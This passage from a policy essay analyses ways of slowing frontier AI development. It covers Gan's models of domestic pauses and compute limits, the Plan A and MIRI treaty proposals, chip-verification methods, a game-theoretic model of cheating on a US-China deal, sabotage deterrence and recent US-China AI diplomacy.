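|---|---|---|---|
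| None | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute used for customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Research limited to 5% of compute, 25% for safety | 41% | 31% | 86% |
| Only older models allowed for AI research | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 47% | 99% |

With no follower, the risk ceiling would lower the probability from 75% to 65%, and the limit to older models would lower it to 68%. Both fail against a racing follower because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most capable and each month is most dangerous. The follower then gets close and adds its own danger. A limit on research compute spreads the delay over the whole period, so the leader spends less of the extra time at the most dangerous stage.

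The second and third rows show that a pause achieves much more if the freed compute goes to safety research. The AI Futures Project's simplest emergency measure is a pause in which companies use all their compute to serve customers. In Gan's model, the United States would also lose its lead if such a pause lasted 12 months.

The two sides differ on several assumptions, including whether China would respond. Gan assumes the follower races at full speed whatever the leader does, while the AI Futures Project thinks China might adopt similar rules because it also wants to avoid disaster. If it did, domestic rules could become an informal international limit, and the danger from the follower would shrink.

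Another question is whether extra time is more useful late in the process. The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come when AI is already very capable, because such AI could help with safety research. In Gan's calibration, safety research progresses at the same rate however capable the AI is. If capable AI does make safety research much faster, Gan's results understate the value of rules that slow development late in the process.

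It matters even more whether the danger from both sides ends when one of them completes its takeoff. The first column of probabilities assumes that it does, perhaps because the winner can defend against the other's AI. If the danger continues, the risk remains above 85% under every rule in the table.

The last column also assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. Gan tests a somewhat looser limit, allowing 7.7% of compute for research, and gets a 90% probability when both sides' takeoffs run to completion. The probability would fall to 51% if the follower learned as fast as the leader does at full speed, and to 35% if the follower kept its slower safety programme but adopted half of the leader's safety progress. This is a strong argument for the AI Futures Project's proposal to publish safety research, since Chinese companies could then use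 it too.

All these percentages depend on the assumed 75% risk, but the ranking of the rules is useful for judging Amodei's proposals. Two of them resemble the two rules that do worst in Gan's model. His waiting period is similar to the limit to older models, and his suggestion to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety is similar to the risk ceiling. Gan gives results for only one version of each rule, so a wait of 60 to 90 days might do less harm, but neither rule is a safe choice while a follower races.

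Limits on research compute look better on both counts. Lifland now prefers them to blocking models by capability level, although he still supports waiting periods. The limits also have to let the leader do enough research to stay ahead, though in Gan's calibration just under 1% of its compute is enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that even a well-designed domestic slowdown could gain only about a year, and Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years.

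### The charge that rules protect the leaders

The administration's phrase "moat-digging" reflects a common suspicion that leading companies want rules smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Lawmakers have tried to protect smaller companies by exempting those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. But Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. For example, a large customer may demand the same safety paperwork from every supplier, whether or not the law requires it.

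A speed limit that applies only to the leaders would hurt them more than it protects them. Suppose the leader normally gains 12 points a year, and a rival improving at the same rate is 4 points behind. If the law halves the leader's speed and exempts the rival, the rival catches up in eight months. The law would have to cover the rival before then to keep it from becoming a leader with no speed limit.

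Revenue is therefore a bad measure of which companies a speed limit should cover. DeepSeek makes some of the best open-weight models, but its annualised revenue in September was only about $500 million. A threshold based on compute or measured capability would exempt ordinary start-ups but cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales.

The suspicion applies more strongly to some designs than to others. A rule that companies must use 70% of their compute for outside customers is easy for OpenAI to meet because it has plenty of customers. A new company with a large cluster and no product would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. A cap on the total compute that each company may use for research would avoid this problem, but it would take far more research compute from the largest companies, which have the most influence over what Congress passes.

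## Slowing down by agreement between states

A domestic law can't stop a developer in another country from catching up. In Gan's model, discussed earlier, a leading country that pauses alone must restart within 12 months or lose its lead. If its rival pauses too, both can wait longer. The modeled probability of catastrophe is 80% when the two countries race, 27% if both pause for 12 months while safety research continues, and 7% if they pause for 24 months. But if the danger continues after one country completes its takeoff, the probability is 79% even with the 24-month pause.

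An agreement between the United States and China would have to define what it limits, detect a breach and leave enough time to respond:

time to detect + time to respond < time the cheat needs to gain a decisive advantage

The time a cheating follower needs to catch up can shrink during a pause. In Gan's pause, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 months a year later. Inspectors who take ten months to discover the cheating would therefore be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year in.

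### Plan A

*AI 2040* introduces Plan A, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 to show what it thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. They let AI advance slowly until 2035, pause when it matches the top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants a "verified slowdown".

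Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, explains how it would work:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Factories sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors from both sides check.
2. They track down existing chips through sales records and other evidence. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
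3. They move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect.
4. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it in both countries at the same rate.

Each government would still regulate its own companies. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimates that the monitoring equipment would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars. Companies would also publish almost all their AI research, so that outsiders could spot unsafe work and other countries could catch up. During the pause, expert-level AI systems in heavily guarded data centres would work on making superintelligence safe. If they hadn't succeeded by 2040, the pause could continue.

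Plan A suggests that China might agree because it shares some of the fears and is currently behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. It still puts the chance of the plan, or something like it, happening at only 5–20%. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

One objection is that chips would pile up during the slowdown, and countries could quickly turn them to capability research if the deal collapsed. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* credits Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, with comparing this compute to "dry tinder". Kokotajlo thinks countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much of it as before the deal. The plan therefore calls for countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down. But a government that has just decided to race has no reason to destroy its own data centres,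 so the plan would work only if the other side could force it to.

A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, predicts that following the plan would not achieve its authors' goals. Kokotajlo expects something closer to the Allies' planning in the Second World War than to a single treaty, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. That would be more flexible, but it would give the sides more chances to disagree about what they had promised.

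### A treaty that stops much earlier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligence, wants to halt progress before AI reaches expert level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that could last for decades. It would limit how many calculations a developer may use to train a model.

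| Calculations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| above 10²⁴ | banned |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | needs approval and monitoring |
| below 10²² | unrestricted |

Training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, so the treaty would ban new training runs on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips in one place. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

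If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling three- to tenfold a year, then after 7 to 15 months a developer could train a model as good as R1 without exceeding the limit. The treaty therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. This ban would be much harder to enforce than the limit on training, because a researcher can work out an idea without a data centre and test it on a few chips.

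Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that their treaty would give up useful AI and America's lead, and that inspections could expose sensitive information. They also say the political will for it doesn't yet exist, and suggest building up to it in stages. Plan A requires less sacrifice at first, but its pause begins when AI can already do most AI research, so a country that broke the agreement could advance very quickly. MIRI's treaty would avoid that danger if governments adopted it early enough.

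### What inspectors can check

Both proposals rely on counting chips and monitoring how they are used. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says it is possible now or in the near future to check how much compute a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it is used for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that physical inspections could start immediately if countries let inspectors in.

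| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare declared chips with sales and power records | whether a declaration is plausible | usable now, but weak for smuggled chips |
| Count chips and install cameras | whether declared chips stay in place | usable now, with access |
| Satellites and other intelligence | large undeclared data centres | usable now |
| Location checks built into chips | whether a chip has moved | needs development, and many older chips may lack support |
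| Record and rerun samples of the work | whether chips run the declared model or program | small pilots |
| Prove that a machine's memory is empty | whether it hides another model | research |

Methods for showing what a chip is doing are the least developed. Inspectors could attach a device that copies the data passing between machines, then rerun random samples on a trusted computer to see whether the results match what the operator declared. If 1% of the work was undeclared, 300 samples would have a 95% chance of catching some of it, provided the device copied all the data.

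Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes two pilots. Amodo, a hardware company, is building a system of this kind on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing other methods on racks of H100s. A government-funded team tries to defeat those methods and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in promoting verification, and the pilots are far smaller than a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. Astral Codex Ten says the technology Plan A needs would take one to two years to develop.

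Inspectors could also miss some chips altogether. Plan A expects 1.5% of chips to stay hidden. In a country with a million advanced chips, that would be 15,000, about seven times as many as DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. But a secret project would fall far behind if it couldn't get more. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with 1.5% of a country's chips would move at 12% of the speed possible with all of them. It would need almost 12 years to make the progress that a full programme with growing compute makes in its first year. The AI Futures Project similarly estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Plan A's openness could shorten this, since the secret project could read everyone else's research.

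### Gan's agreement game

Even a country that benefits from an agreement may gain more by secretly breaking it. In November 2026, Gan published a game-theoretic model of how much monitoring would prevent this and whether both countries would pay for it.

Each country values survival at 1 and full control of the technology at a further 4. They share control equally if both pause or both advance, but a country that advances undetected gets all of it. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. A country's payoffs before the cost of monitoring are then:

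| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| Country pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Country advances | 3.2 | 1.0 |

For example, a mutual pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whether or not its rival pauses, so both advance and get 1.0.

Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers cheating in time can restart its own programme. The cheat then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. If *p* is the probability of timely discovery, cheating doesn't pay when

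*p* × 1.0 + (1 − *p*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so *p* must be at least 32%. Suppose inspectors would uncover a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, and the other country has *w* months in which it can still respond. The probability of timely discovery is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when

*m* = 0.383 / *w*

Each country must also be willing to accept monitoring. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*, and cooperation is otherwise worth 1.5 more than racing, so *m* can't exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Together, the two conditions require a response window of at least 6.9 months.

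The window shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed, *m* | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 18.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth, so the countries would rather race. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold through month 31.8. The game ends then because a country that cheated later couldn't catch up before Gan's pause is due to end at month 36. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need a 13.8-month window, which is longer than the one they have on the first day, so no agreement could begin.

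How long cooperation lasts also depends on other terms. If a country needs two months to restart after discovering a breach, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If the follower also commits to matching the leader's safety research, cooperation lasts until month 25.5, because it becomes safer and therefore more valuable.

Even with sufficient monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. The game's result depends on governments comparing payoffs as Gan does, and a reckless or desperate government might cheat anyway. Cutting its chance of success to 10% on the first day would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

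### How much the dates depend on assumptions

Gan chose the game's values of survival and control, its costs and its probabilities of catastrophe without evidence. The follower's lag and catch-up time are also assumptions. Gan further assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breach by the leader.

In the game, overtaking a paused rival is decisive in itself. But in Gan's calibration, a leader that didn't respond to a follower's breach until the scheduled restart would still finish the takeoff first, so a government that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from a breach.

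The risks in the game are also lower than those in Gan's main model, where a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. At that risk, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating. Six months of safety research would lower the risk enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation would then hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

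The exact dates therefore mean little, but Plan A's 60-month pause runs far past all of them. Plan A also lets other countries catch up, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the two countries are equal, and a secret programme gains a decisive lead once it has made as much progress as a full-speed programme makes in the first 12 months. By Gan's formula, a country that cheated four years into the pause would need only about one month to gain that lead. For the agreement to survive, monitoring would have to cost about 15% of what Gan assumes. If compute doubled only once a year, the country would need 3.4 months, roughly long enough for the agreement to survive if monitoring cost half what Gan assumes.

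In Gan's game, a cheating state uses its whole research programme in secret. Plan A would prevent this by keeping almost all chips in data centres with foreign auditors. A government could still run a slow project on hidden chips. It could also expel the auditors and use all its chips, but its rival would notice at once and could restart without delay. The race would then resume with years of accumulated compute. An open breakdown is therefore probably a greater danger to Plan A than secret cheating, so limiting the growth of compute may matter more than improving inspections.

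### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments could also try to stop each other without an agreement. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from cyberattacks to strikes on its data centres. Supporters compare this to nuclear deterrence and argue that the leading AI powers are already in this position.

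Sabotage needs no treaty or inspectors. The threat of sabotage may also be more believable than Gan's threat to restart, because a government that thinks a race would probably end in disaster has little reason to join one but does have a reason to stop its rival's project.

The main difficulty is knowing when to act. A nuclear attack is hard to miss, but a dangerous advance in AI may look like any other training run or come from a new method that outsiders can't see, so governments would have to act on uncertain intelligence. If a government had a 5% chance each year of wrongly concluding that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would have about a 40% chance of making that mistake at least once in ten years.

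A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could also start a war. If the attacker chose a cyberattack to avoid this, the damage might last only weeks, and the developer would still have its methods and probably copies of its models. States that feared sabotage would disperse or bury their data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

The threat could still help enforce an agreement, because inspections would make it clearer when a country had broken the terms. Relying on the threat instead of an agreement is likely to be dangerous and to gain only short delays.

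### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to much less than either proposal would require. At the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). Their statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where China's State Council uses "AI". Neither statement mentions a limit on development. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

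Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, there was still no public information on who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A hotline could keep one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't show whether either side is secretly training a stronger model.

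China has publicly supported cooperation, calling its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). When Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). None of this shows that China would accept a pause or foreign inspectors, since a country that is behind gives up little by supporting cooperation as long as nobody asks it to stop.

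At the Shenzhen meeting, the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That could reduce the risk of accidental war, but it doesn't affect how fast companies build new models.

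### Countries outside a deal

Trump's opposition to global rules makes a worldwide treaty unlikely for now. A deal between the United States and China could start without other countries but would need them to last. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next closest developer outside the two countries would probably reach the frontier in a couple of years. American or Chinese researchers could also move to a country outside the deal. Joint control of new chips would slow AI development there, and Plan A and MIRI's treaty would both use that control to bring other countries in. Plan A offers them data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth it creates. MIRI's treaty offers security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions as a possible alternative.

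Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have leverage of their own. Astral Codex Ten is too confident when it describes the places that make AI chips outside the United States and China as "client states kept on very short leashes". These three countries would have to let inspectors into some of their most valuable companies, and any limit on chip production would reduce those companies' sales, so all three governments have good reason to demand a say in the rules.

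### Do chip controls help or hinder a deal?

Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The two aims can support each other, because a follower with fewer chips takes longer to catch up, which gives the leader more time to respond if the follower breaks the agreement. But the effect is small in Gan's model. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter increases its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader increases the catch-up time to 14.9 months, so better security for research may help more than chip controls.

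Export controls can also make a deal less attractive to China. If the leader could expect 60% of the control in a race instead of half, cooperation in Gan's game would hold for only 2.9 months instead of 18.9. The follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more from cheating. This result assumes that each country gets the same share from an agreement as it would from a race. But the United States could offer China better terms, such as access to chips.

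For now, the controls cause friction. The United States tightened them just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute remained unresolved. Analysts quoted in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (CNA, 2026) see the new limits as a test of the countries' fragile détente. The controls could also lead China to declare less compute than it has, since a full declaration would mean admitting that it owns smuggled chips. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would reduce this problem.

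The controls give Washington leverage only if it is willing to relax them in return for something. It could, for example, sell China advanced chips for use only in data centres that American inspectors can visit. This would give China a reason to accept inspections, but it would also bring China's compute closer to America's. With as much compute as the leader, the follower in Gan's model would catch up in 4.4 months. An agreement could still begin if monitoring cost half as much as Gan assumes, so Washington would need cheaper inspections before it sold China that many chips.
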